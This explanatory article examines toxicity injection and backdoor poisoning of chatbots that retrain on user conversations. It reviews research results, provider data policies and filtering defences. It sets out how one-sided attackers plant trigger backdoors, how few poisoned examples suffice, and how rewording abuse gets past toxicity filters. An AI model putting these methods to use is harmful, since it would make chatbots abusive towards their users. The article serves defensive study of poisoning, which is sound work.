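# Defending chatbots against injected toxicity and backdoors when the attacker controls one side of the conversation

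## Chatbots that learn from their users, and what one speaker can control

A toxicity injection attack is an attempt to make a chatbot abusive by talking to it. The attacker opens ordinary user accounts, talks to the chatbot, and counts on its developer to train the next version of the model on those conversations. The new version may then be abusive in general, or only when somebody uses a particular word. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) defines toxic language as any language that harms a user, from profanity to threats of violence. A developer can intervene in the training data, during training, in the finished model or in the live conversation. How useful each intervention is depends on how a message becomes training data and how much of that process an outsider can influence.

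The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft promised in its launch post that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Microsoft soon took Tay down, after hostile users made it toxic. Weeks and colleagues think those users probably did this by hand.

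The Tay episode is weak technical evidence. Microsoft's launch post mentions two mechanisms, general learning from conversation and a record for each user, but it doesn't show which one produced the abuse. General learning would change the chatbot for everybody, while a user record would change it only for that user. Weeks and colleagues read Tay as a case of retraining, but they also complain that the incident gave little information about how training after deployment puts toxicity into a language model, so they ran their own experiments to try to find out.

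### How a conversation becomes training data

A modern chatbot is a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early predictions are close to random. Training adjusts the weights in small steps over millions of sentences, until plausible endings such as "right" or "around" get high probabilities.

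To make a chatbot out of a general language model, developers fine-tune it, which means that they continue the training on a smaller collection of dialogues. They cut each dialogue into context-response pairs. The context $c$ is the last $K$ turns of the conversation, and the response $r$ is the turn that came next, which the model should learn to produce. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the model $M$ to make this sum as large as possible:

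$$\mathcal{L}(c,r)=\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log M_\theta(r_t \mid c,\, r_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $r_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The sum covers only the response tokens, each conditioned on the context. The model therefore learns to say what the response's writer wrote, in situations chosen by whoever wrote the context.

In dialogue-based learning, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a launched chatbot on its recent conversations with users and releases the update. This data is appealing because it is cheap and realistic. In *BlenderBot 3*, a report on a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that collecting data from paid crowdworkers does not scale, and that crowdworkers may not care about the things real users care about. They planned to train the model in large successive batches, so its weights would stay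 fixed during conversations. This leaves the developer some time between a hostile conversation and the training run that would include it.

Weeks and colleagues built their experiments from ten-turn threads in which the chatbot and its users alternated, and set $K$ to three. If the chatbot speaks first, one thread gives the following pairs.

| Target reply, from the user's side | Context |
|---|---|
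| Turn 2 | Turn 1 |
| Turn 4 | Turns 1 to 3 |
| Turn 6 | Turns 3 to 5 |
| Turn 8 | Turns 5 to 7 |
| Turn 10 | Turns 7 to 9 |

Ten turns yield only five pairs because the chatbot's own turns never serve as targets. The 24,000 threads that Weeks and colleagues generated for each chatbot therefore gave 120,000 pairs. (The "users" in those threads were other chatbots. Using people would have been expensive and ethically awkward.)

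Dropping the chatbot's turns makes sense if users mean well. A model that trains on its own replies reinforces the mistakes it already makes, whereas people's messages are usually better than the chatbot's and can correct it. Under attack, however, the rule discards the only turns that the attacker could not write, so someone who controls the user's side for a whole thread writes all five targets.

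In the table, turn 4 is the target of one pair and also part of the context for turn 6. An attacker can therefore use two successive messages to write both part of a context and the response they want the model to learn for it, without altering the chatbot's replies.

It is less clear how far this applies to today's assistants. Shuster and colleagues point out that copying the user works when both sides talk in much the same way, and it brought large improvements in LIGHT, an earlier deployed dialogue system. It does not directly suit an assistant, because people who ask a chatbot for help do not want it to learn to ask them for help. Developers of assistants can instead use signals such as written comments on a bad answer, a reward inferred from the user's reaction, or a ranking of several candidate replies. A hostile user can falsify any of these, but the model no longer automatically learns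 to say what the user says. The attack in its pure form is therefore a greater threat to chatbots that make conversation than to those that do tasks. Companion apps are the obvious targets. Weeks and colleagues name Replika, which had more than ten million downloads on Google's app store and trained on its users' conversations.

### One side of the conversation, or both

Most of what follows concerns a one-sided attacker, who runs one or more user accounts and writes whatever those accounts send. Software agents can operate these accounts without supervision. If the service collects ratings, the attacker can submit those too. The attacker cannot write the chatbot's replies, see or change the training code, or choose which conversations the developer keeps. In an open forum, where several people talk to the chatbot in one thread, honest users may also write some of the user-side turns.

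Pasting text gives a user a little more control. A user can paste text laid out as a transcript, with invented lines for the chatbot or other people. Whether the chatbot treats those lines as real turns depends on how the software marks who is speaking. BlenderBot 3 puts a plain-text label in front of each speaker's turns, and a user can type the same label. Pasted material can also reach the training data. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive but may include anything the user copies directly into the conversation.

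A two-sided attacker supplies whole dialogues, both the user's turns and the replies that the model learns from. Virginia Tech, where Weeks and colleagues did their work, describes how this can happen when a developer hands the training to a third party that slips toxic language into the data. Such an attacker can pair any context with any reply as often as they like, whereas a one-sided attacker has to work around whatever the chatbot says between the attacker's turns.

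Many studies of backdoors in chatbots assume a two-sided attacker, so their results may not apply to a one-sided one. A two-sided attacker could write anything that a one-sided attacker can get into the data, so a defence that stopped every two-sided attack of a given size would also stop the one-sided ones. But experiments only show that a defence stopped the particular attacks tested, and a one-sided attack may look quite different from those.

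Poisoning the next model is also different from steering the current conversation. All chatbots condition their replies on the conversation so far, so abuse can draw abuse in return from a model whose weights never change. People other than the attacker see these replies only if the conversation is public, as in an open forum. Steering normally lasts as long as the attacker's text stays in the context, which was three turns for the chatbots of Weeks and colleagues. Memory features can extend it. BlenderBot 3 stores short summaries of what users say in long-term memory and retrieves them later, so one conversation can influence another without retraining.

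The two attacks can also reinforce each other. If a user provokes the chatbot into an abusive reply, the rule against training on the chatbot's turns keeps that reply out of the training targets, but the reply still becomes context for the user's next message.

### Two aims, and how to measure them

Indiscriminate injection is poisoning that aims to make the chatbot toxic towards any input. The attacker controls roughly how many messages get an abusive answer, but not which ones. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model misbehave when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise, where the trigger may be a word, a phrase or a pattern in the conversation. Honest users can activate a backdoor without knowing it, for instance if the attacker has chosen a phrase that people with certain political beliefs tend to use. In an open forum, the attacker can also use the trigger in front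 of others. Backdoors are harder to notice than indiscriminate injection because a developer who tests the chatbot on ordinary messages sees nothing wrong.

The main measure of harm is the response toxicity rate (RTR), the percentage of test inputs to which the chatbot gives a reply that a classifier labels toxic. An RTR is hard to interpret without knowing the type of input. Weeks and colleagues report it separately for clean inputs, toxic inputs, and clean inputs with a trigger inserted. When a backdoor succeeds, RTR is high on triggered inputs and low on clean ones. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. When the attacker wants toxicity, ASR is the RTR on triggered inputs, but the term also covers backdoors with other goals.

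Labelling errors carry over into both figures. A toxicity classifier has a precision, the share of the texts it flags that really are toxic, and a recall, the share of all toxic texts that it flags. The classifier that Weeks and colleagues trained had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 65.9%. In a dataset with 1,000 toxic texts, it would catch 659, miss 341 and wrongly flag about 29 harmless texts. They deliberately tuned it towards precision because they preferred to understate a chatbot's toxicity rather than overstate it. If the same error rates held for chatbot replies, a measured RTR of 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 29%.

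Attack strength is measured by the injection rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has poisoned, and this rate depends on the unit counted. Weeks and colleagues count threads, and they treat a thread as poisoned if it contains at least one toxic message from the attacker. In their backdoor experiments, two of the five user turns in a poisoned thread were toxic and two more carried the trigger, so poisoning 10% of threads put toxic targets into only about 4% of the pairs. A study that counted pairs or whole dialogues would report a different injection rate for the same attack.

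Defences look most effective against attackers who don't adapt to them. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and changes the attack accordingly. The adaptive attacker in Weeks and colleagues' tests did this without access to the developer's toxicity classifier, by practising against a publicly available one.

### Which providers train on user conversations

Most of the large chatbots learn from their users. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. It concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and that some offer no way to opt out. In September 2026, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and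 Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

Anthropic adopted this position only in August 2025. Until then, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, the company trained only on the chats of users who had opted in. Now it may train on users' chats unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as a choice that each user makes at sign-up or in a pop-up window, and exempts business customers and users of its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model.

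OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but by default does not train on business or API data, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Meta says that its training sources include people's interactions with its AI features and that it adds new data on a rolling basis. Since 2025, that data has included questions people in the European Union ask its assistant, as Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025).

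Ratings give attackers a second way to get text into the training data. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, in its October 2026 version, has a similar exception. With the "Keep activity" setting off, Google does not train on a user's future chats unless the user sends feedback, and then it can use both the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats. When a user rates a response, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Ratings are presumably much rarer than conversations, so a given number of hostile accounts would contribute a larger share of the ratings than of the conversations.

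Letting users opt out of having their conversations used for training protects their privacy but doesn't prevent poisoning, because an attacker won't opt out. Opt-outs may even make poisoning slightly easier, since each honest user who opts out shrinks the pool of conversations the attacker has to outweigh.

A large user base, by contrast, makes poisoning harder. One per cent of Weeks and colleagues' data was 240 threads, which a single machine can produce. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, and a handful of accounts could not produce anywhere near one per cent of their conversations. However, an attacker needs only a share of the conversations the company selects for training, and none of these companies publishes how many it selects.

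The policies are also vague about how the companies use a user's messages in training. Google's is the most specific: human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether the responses were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. In those chats, the reviewer writes the target reply and the attacker supplies only context. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not say whether they ever use a user's own message as a reply for the model to copy.

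## How toxic a chatbot becomes when nothing defends it

Weeks and colleagues gave their attacker favourable conditions. The chatbot learned to copy whatever its users wrote, and no filter removed hostile messages before training. Their results are the baseline for every defence, since a defence is only worth having if it makes the chatbot less toxic.

They attacked two small chatbots. They made the first, DD-BART, by fine-tuning BART, a general language model with 140 million parameters (weights), on 13,118 everyday conversations from websites for learners of English. The second was a 400-million-parameter version of the original BlenderBot, a forerunner of BlenderBot 3. Its developers fine-tuned it on dialogues that display personality, knowledge and empathy, and they argue that this training keeps toxicity down.

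The chatbots that stood in for honest users opened each thread with a line of harmless small talk. At each injection rate, from 1% to 40% of threads, Weeks and colleagues trained five copies of each chatbot on random halves of the 120,000 pairs and averaged the results. They tested every copy on 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 toxic ones. To provoke the chatbot as much as possible, they took the toxic inputs from Reddit exchanges in which a toxic comment had received a toxic reply. The figures for toxic inputs are therefore closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary rude user would see.

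### What one speaker can teach

Suppose the attacker answers every chatbot turn in a thread with abuse. The first abusive message follows a harmless turn, so the model learns from that pair to answer harmless text with abuse. In the other four pairs, the three-turn context also includes the attacker's previous message, so the model learns to answer abuse with abuse.

If the attacker poisons 30 of 100 threads, the 70 honest threads give 350 pairs in which a clean context leads to a clean reply. The poisoned threads add 30 pairs in which a clean context leads to abuse and 120 in which a toxic context does. Abuse therefore follows about 8% of clean contexts (30 out of 380) and every toxic one. A model trained on this data should be toxic mostly in reply to toxic messages, and the experiments found that it was. The table gives the RTR, in per cent, for the indiscriminate attack that did best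 overall.

| Threads poisoned | DD-BART, clean inputs | DD-BART, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, clean inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 9.58 | 0.20 | 4.64 |
| 10% | 3.42 | 37.80 | 2.66 | 24.38 |
| 30% | 21.98 | 60.52 | 7.60 | 40.06 |
| 40% | 35.40 | 66.54 | 8.70 | 42.88 |

At 1%, polite users would hardly notice the attack, but toxic inputs already drew toxic replies about 5% to 14% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the source of the attacker's messages. A developer who tested the new version only with friendly messages would miss this.

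In the attack shown in the table, the abusive messages came from a chatbot that Weeks and colleagues had trained to be toxic. They also tried drawing abusive tweets at random from a dataset and prompting a general-purpose language model to be rude. On toxic inputs, these alternatives sometimes worked just as well. On clean inputs they were much weaker, and even at 30%, neither got either chatbot above 2%. Weeks and colleagues think that abuse is easier to learn when it fits the conversation. That would explain why random tweets did badly, but the prompted model, which also responded to the conversation, did little better.

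Making a model toxic towards polite people is hard even for someone who controls all of the training data. Weeks and colleagues fine-tuned their toxic chatbot on 249,000 toxic pairs from Reddit, but it gave toxic replies to clean inputs only 40% of the time. They attribute this low rate to BART's earlier training on mostly clean text, and got around it by sampling several replies and keeping the most toxic. The 35.40% that DD-BART reached with two-fifths of its threads poisoned is high compared with that 40%.

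### Backdoors, and what repetition buys

To plant a backdoor, the attacker sends a harmless message that contains the trigger, lets the chatbot answer, and then replies with abuse. In training, the abuse is the target response and the trigger is part of its context. Because the same trigger appears in many conversations on different topics, the model learns to treat it as the cue for abuse. In a two-party conversation, however, the attacker can't put the trigger directly before the toxic reply, because the chatbot's turn comes in between.

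Weeks and colleagues ran this attack with the same toxic chatbot as before and with a second one, trained on less data, that repeated itself more. These are the RTRs on triggered inputs, in per cent.

| Threads poisoned | DD-BART, varied abuse | DD-BART, repetitive abuse | BlenderBot, varied abuse | BlenderBot, repetitive abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 7.44 |
| 5% | 48.80 | 68.34 | 8.06 | 28.40 |
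| 10% | 74.82 | 81.56 | 6.48 | 70.58 |
| 30% | 89.62 | 97.02 | 2.18 | 99.50 |

Without the trigger, the chatbots were almost never toxic. At 30%, the highest toxicity rate was 3.28%, for DD-BART with varied abuse, and the other three combinations stayed below 1%. Automatic scores for coherence and grammar hardly changed.

Weeks and colleagues conclude that it is harder to backdoor a chatbot in this way than a text classifier, for which earlier work reached over 99% success by poisoning 10% of the data. This is probably true, but the comparison exaggerates the gap, because poisoning 10% of threads here poisons only 4% of pairs. At 20% of threads, or 8% of pairs, the repetitive backdoor reached 97.20% on both chatbots. The chatbot's task is also harder, since it has to compose something abusive rather than change one label. An attacker who controls one side of the conversation can still install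 a backdoor, though less easily than one who can edit the dataset.

Repetition made a modest difference on DD-BART and a huge one on BlenderBot. We would expect this if a model learns to produce a particular string of words after a trigger more easily than it learns to be abusive in general after it. Repetition also makes the attack easier to detect, since the developer can search the training data for messages that recur suspiciously often. How much easier is unclear, because Weeks and colleagues did not test a duplicate filter. Their repetitive chatbot's messages shared longer stretches of text but were not all identical, so a search for exact copies would probably miss many of them.

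Results also varied widely between runs. At a 1% injection rate, the repetitive backdoor on BlenderBot averaged 7.44% with a standard deviation of 11.11 points over five runs, so it must have taken hold partly in some runs and barely at all in others. At 10%, the standard deviation was still almost 15 points. One successful run of a defence at a low injection rate is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

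### Does training on kind conversations protect a chatbot?

BlenderBot ended up less toxic than DD-BART in most of these experiments, and Weeks and colleagues suspect that its empathetic training data is why. If they are right, training on such data is an easy defence that developers can put in place before any attack begins. But the two chatbots differ in many other ways, which could also explain the result.

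BlenderBot's advantage over DD-BART depends on the attacker. When the prompted language model supplied the abuse in 30% of threads, the two were about equally toxic on clean inputs (1.92% and 1.96%), and BlenderBot was more toxic on toxic inputs (43.22% against 31.34%). BlenderBot was much less toxic than DD-BART only when the abuse came from the toxic chatbot, which Weeks and colleagues had built from BART, the same model that underlies DD-BART. That shared origin may be why DD-BART learned the chatbot's abuse so readily.

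The training settings differed too. DD-BART processed eight pairs at a time and BlenderBot 128, which gave DD-BART roughly 45,000 weight updates and BlenderBot 2,800. BlenderBot's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was only seven times as high, so DD-BART may have had more opportunity to change. BlenderBot learned to predict the new conversations very well, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because copies of BlenderBot had played its honest users, which made those conversations easy for it to predict.

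BlenderBot may not have resisted the attack on clean inputs. By the arithmetic above, at injection rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, abuse follows 0.2%, 2.2% and 7.9% of clean contexts in the training data. BlenderBot's RTRs on clean inputs were 0.20%, 2.66% and 7.60%, so it was about as abusive as its data, while DD-BART was much more abusive. The match could be a coincidence, because it doesn't hold at 40%, where BlenderBot's RTR was below the rate in the data, or with the other two sources of abuse, which had less effect. Still, DD-BART's behaviour seems to need explaining at least as much as BlenderBot's.

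In the backdoor attack with varied abuse, BlenderBot's RTR on triggered inputs peaked at 8.06% when the attacker poisoned 5% of threads, then fell as the attacker poisoned more. Empathetic training doesn't explain why more poisoning weakened the backdoor, or why the attack succeeded almost completely against the same chatbot when the abuse was repetitive.

In *Optimus*, a later defence paper from the same laboratory, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) first poisoned three undefended models. These included BlenderBot again and Llama-2-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter assistant that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They used two types of toxic data. "Offensive" data contained insults, threats and hate speech. "Specialised" data contained replies that are harmful because of the message they answer, such as agreeing with a bigoted remark or ignoring signs that the user may harm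 themselves. The table gives RTRs on toxic contexts, in per cent, and the injection rate here is a share of pairs.

| Poison | BART | BlenderBot | Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, 30% of pairs | 22.8 | 14.2 | 50.8 |
| Specialised, 10% of pairs | 79.8 | 69.9 | 59.6 |

BlenderBot was again less toxic than BART, but its RTR was still high, at 69.9%. A chatbot with a habit of sympathising might avoid insults yet readily agree with a bigot. BART also went through its training data at least twice as many times as BlenderBot, so BlenderBot's lower toxicity could still be due to either its kind data or its lighter training. Llama-2-Chat had by far the most safety training of the three and became the most offensive, although Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned it by a different method and at a much higher learning rate.

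A model's resistance to one attack is also a poor predictor of its resistance to another. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors on models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size. Llama-3.1-8B, a newer Meta model, was the most susceptible to a backdoor that switches off refusals, but it largely resisted one that causes misclassification, which worked almost every time on the smallest models.

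Empathetic training data may well help a little. Testing this would require fine-tuning two copies of one model, one on empathetic dialogue and one on ordinary dialogue, and then poisoning both with the same training settings. Until someone runs that test, developers shouldn't count empathetic data as a defence.

### Is it the share or the number that matters?

Weeks and colleagues always trained on 60,000 pairs, so raising the injection rate increased both the share and the number of poisoned examples, and their experiments can't separate the two effects. The difference matters a lot for a big service, because millions of honest users would force an attacker to inject far more examples if toxicity depends on the share, but would offer little protection if it depends on the number.

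*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The study, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examined pretraining, the long initial training on internet text that precedes fine-tuning. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, although 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

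The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to dialogue-based learning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted this curve to the results, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta,n)=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

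Solving the formula for an ASR of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the attacker needs only about four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact numbers mean little, but the number needed clearly depends only weakly on dataset size. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its backdoor, which makes a model answer harmful requests with "Sure", took hold between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, with similar results for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models of one and eight billion parameters.

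The one-sided backdoor looks inefficient given the number of poisoned examples it used. When the attacker poisoned 1% of threads, each training run contained about 240 toxic replies to triggered contexts, and the model trained on each one six times. That is roughly the number of documents that was enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining, and several times the number needed in fine-tuning, yet the one-sided backdoor had almost no effect when the abuse was varied.

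Several differences could account for this. Souly and colleagues' attacker wrote whole documents and could put the gibberish straight after the trigger. Gibberish is also simple to learn, and an attack during pretraining doesn't have to overcome the civility that a deployed chatbot has already learned. The learning rate matters too. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages after a trigger, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. DD-BART's learning rate was a fiftieth of the one Souly and colleagues used for Llama. So the number of examples an attacker needs may be nearly constant as the dataset grows, but it varies with the attack, model and training method.

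The finding also concerns only backdoors, and there is good reason to doubt that it extends to indiscriminate injection. Honest users rarely write the trigger, so adding more of their conversations does little to weaken a backdoor. But an indiscriminate attacker wants the model to respond abusively to ordinary messages, and every honest conversation is a counterexample. The share of toxic conversations therefore probably matters for indiscriminate injection, which fits with BlenderBot being roughly as toxic as its training data.

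A large provider's exposure depends heavily on how it selects conversations for training. If it trains on all of them, a growing user base dilutes an indiscriminate attack but does little against a backdoor. If it draws a fixed number at random, growth protects against both, because fewer of the attacker's conversations get into the sample.

Small amounts of poison don't always work, either. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which concerns models that act as agents, may be an example. Poisoning 0.01% or less of the pretraining data produced a backdoor that fired on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training. Each rate was tested in a single run, and lowering the rate also lowered the number of poisoned documents, so the result doesn't show that the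 share of poisoned data is what matters.

### Larger models, real users and later rounds of training

DD-BART and BlenderBot are tiny by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the one-sided experiment on a model with a billion parameters or more. Cheruvu and colleagues reran it on DD-BART with the original code and data, using the version where the attacker rewords the abuse to get past a toxicity classifier. With no defence, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 54.78% of toxic inputs (56.80% in the original experiment), 62.18% of triggered inputs (originally 61.56%) and 13.76% of clean inputs (originally 18.74%). The results are therefore fairly repeatable, at least in the laboratory that first obtained them.

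The most recent dialogue attacks on larger models need control of both sides. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) describes backdoors planted in two psychological counselling models of seven and eight billion parameters. After the trigger, the model steers the client towards the attacker's goal, in some versions over many turns. The attack assumes that two accomplices contribute conversations to the training data, one as the client and the other as the counsellor, and the model learns from the counsellor's replies. The results show that larger models can learn subtle, drawn-out misbehaviour from poisoned dialogue, but not that somebody who only plays the client could teach it to them.

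The simulated users are another weakness, and Weeks and colleagues admit they don't know how simulating users affected the attacks. These users only made small talk, so nearly all the abuse in the data came from the attacker. Real people swear at chatbots, quote insults and lose their tempers, so a real service would start with more toxicity in its data, and the attacker's contribution would be harder to pick out.

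Finally, the experiments stop after one round of training, while dialogue-based learning continues for as long as the service runs. A chatbot that has turned abusive may provoke honest users into abusive replies, which would become toxic training targets in the next round without any help from the attacker. But if the attacker leaves, clean conversations may gradually reduce the damage. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. An attacker who wants lasting results would probably have to keep injecting poison.

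## Filtering toxic conversations out of the training data

The simplest way to stop a toxicity injection attack is to remove the attacker's messages from the data before training. The developer runs a toxicity classifier over the collected conversations to score each context-response pair, usually between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold, drops every pair that scores above it, and fine-tunes the chatbot on the rest. A lower threshold removes more toxic pairs but also more harmless ones.

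Even a good classifier leaves some abuse behind. Suppose the developer has 40,000 pairs, of which 12,000 are toxic, and the classifier never raises a false alarm. If its recall is 90%, it misses 1,200 toxic pairs, which make up 4.1% of the remaining data. If its recall is 70%, it misses 3,600, or 11.4% of what remains. In general, if $p$ is the toxic share before filtering, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of harmless pairs that the filter wrongly drops, the toxic share afterwards is:

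$$p'=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Filtering in effect lowers the injection rate. Whether that is enough depends on how much the chatbot learns from the toxic conversations the filter misses.

The attacker can also compensate for filtering by sending more toxic messages. If the filter has recall $r$, getting $n$ toxic pairs past it takes about $n/(1-r)$ attempts, which is $10n$ at 90% recall and about $3.3n$ at 70%. Automated accounts make this feasible, although the extra messages may make the accounts easier to spot.

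### A filter that matches the attack

Weeks and colleagues tested training-data filters against attacks that poison 30% of threads. They also tested a two-stage filter, which screens the chatbot's replies as well as the training data, and control tokens, which label toxic training replies instead of removing them. They ran each defence against a non-adaptive attacker and against an adaptive one, who takes the defence into account.

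They tried two classifiers as filters. One was their own small language model, trained on Wikipedia comments, which they also used to measure RTR. The other was Perspective, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of short texts. The table gives RTRs in per cent for the non-adaptive attacker.

| Chatbot and test inputs | No filter | Own filter | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
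| DD-BART, clean | 21.98 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DD-BART, toxic | 60.52 | 5.86 | 10.86 |
| DD-BART, triggered (varied abuse) | 89.62 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| DD-BART, triggered (repetitive abuse) | 97.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| BlenderBot, clean | 7.60 | 0.00 | 1.42 |
| BlenderBot, toxic | 40.06 | 2.22 | 10.80 |
| BlenderBot, triggered (repetitive abuse) | 99.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Both filters appear to work very well here, and the small number of toxic pairs that got through roughly explains why. The researchers' own filter caught 96.67% of the abuse aimed at DD-BART. The indiscriminate attack on 30% of threads put about 18,000 toxic pairs into each training run, so about 600 got through, as many as an undefended attack on 1% of threads would inject. The undefended 1% attack produced an RTR of 9.58% on toxic inputs, and the filtered 30% attack produced 5.86%.

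But a recall of 96.67% is suspiciously high for a classifier that caught only 65.9% of toxic Wikipedia comments. It is probably so high because of how Weeks and colleagues built their attacker. They trained the toxic chatbot on Reddit comments that this same classifier had scored above 99% for toxicity, then used the classifier again to pick the most toxic of several candidate messages. The filter was therefore tested on messages it had helped to select. A real attacker has no reason to favor messages that the classifier easily detects, so these results are close to a best case for filtering.

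The same classifier filtered the training data and measured RTR, so if it misses some type of abuse and the chatbot learns it, the classifier will probably miss that abuse again in the chatbot's responses. The true rate after filtering could be well above 5.86%. A different classifier graded the results for Perspective, so Perspective's higher RTRs may mean that it caught less abuse, or just that the grader could detect what it had missed.

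It is common to filter training data and evaluate the resulting model with the same toxicity classifier. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, surveyed 241 papers that use or study the Perspective classifier. They describe companies that filtered pretraining data with it and researchers who then used it to evaluate language models, so neither step revealed its errors. A developer can reduce this problem by testing the retrained chatbot with a classifier not used for filtering, or by having people read a sample of its replies.

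At the recommended threshold of 0.9, Perspective caught only 17.3% of the injected abuse, which would have left almost 15,000 of the 18,000 toxic pairs in the data, so Weeks and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5. A high threshold makes sense for moderating comments on a website, where a false alarm silences somebody, but developers can filter training data much more strictly because a false alarm usually removes only one replaceable example.

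Even a threshold of 0.5 may be too lenient. When Cheruvu and colleagues used Perspective at 0.5 on a different collection of dialogues, it wrongly flagged only 0.39% of the harmless pairs but missed nearly half of the offensive ones. The harmless pairs were polite small talk between crowdworkers, though, and real conversations would cause more false alarms.

### Why backdoors are easier to filter out

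In the table, filtering almost eliminates the backdoors but leaves some toxicity in replies to toxic inputs. According to Weeks and colleagues, this is because a filter only has to catch enough poison to break the link between the trigger and the abuse, while a small amount of leftover poison can sustain an indiscriminate attack.

The undefended results fit this explanation. A 30% backdoor attack puts about 7,200 toxic replies into a training run. If the filter catches 96.67% of them, about 240 remain, the same number as in an undefended backdoor attack on 1% of threads. At 1%, the backdoor with varied abuse produced an RTR of 0.10% on DD-BART, while the indiscriminate attack was nearly a hundred times as effective on toxic inputs.

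The two attacks probably differ because of the chatbot's other training data. A message with a trigger in it is otherwise friendly, and the chatbot has been trained on tens of thousands of civil replies to friendly messages, so it needs many examples before one odd word outweighs them. An abusive message is a much more natural cue for an abusive reply. The simulated honest users also never swore at the chatbot, so the training data had hardly any civil replies to insults to counteract the few hundred toxic pairs that the filter missed.

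Partial filtering eliminated inefficient backdoors in small chatbots, but this doesn't show that it stops backdoors in general. By Souly and colleagues' fitted curve, about 34 poisoned examples can be enough to backdoor a larger model, so the 240 left after filtering would be far too many. A filter with 96.67% recall would raise the number an attacker must inject from about 34 to about 1,000, which someone with automated accounts could still manage.

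### An attacker who rewords the abuse

The adaptive attacker in Weeks and colleagues' test uses a public toxicity classifier from the company Unitary as a stand-in for the developer's filter. A program replaces words in each abusive message with near-synonyms until the classifier stops flagging it. If every version is flagged, the attacker sends the one with the lowest toxicity score. These are the resulting RTRs, in per cent.

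| Chatbot and test inputs | No filter | Own filter | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-BART, clean | 18.74 | 8.00 | 6.04 |
| DD-BART, toxic | 56.80 | 36.72 | 31.00 |
| DD-BART, triggered (varied abuse) | 61.56 | 46.56 | 38.70 |
| DD-BART, triggered (repetitive abuse) | 96.38 | 20.28 | 9.00 |
| BlenderBot, clean | 5.74 | 1.62 | 1.06 |
| BlenderBot, toxic | 33.78 | 15.84 | 13.14 |
| BlenderBot, triggered (repetitive abuse) | 96.86 | 2.78 | 2.40 |

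On toxic inputs, the researchers' own filter removed 90% of DD-BART's toxicity when the attacker didn't adapt, but only 35% when the attacker adapted by rewording. The effectiveness of the backdoor with varied abuse recovered even more sharply, from 0.02% to 46.56%. Rewording made that backdoor weaker when there was no filter (61.56% instead of 89.62%), but it was clearly worthwhile for the attacker.

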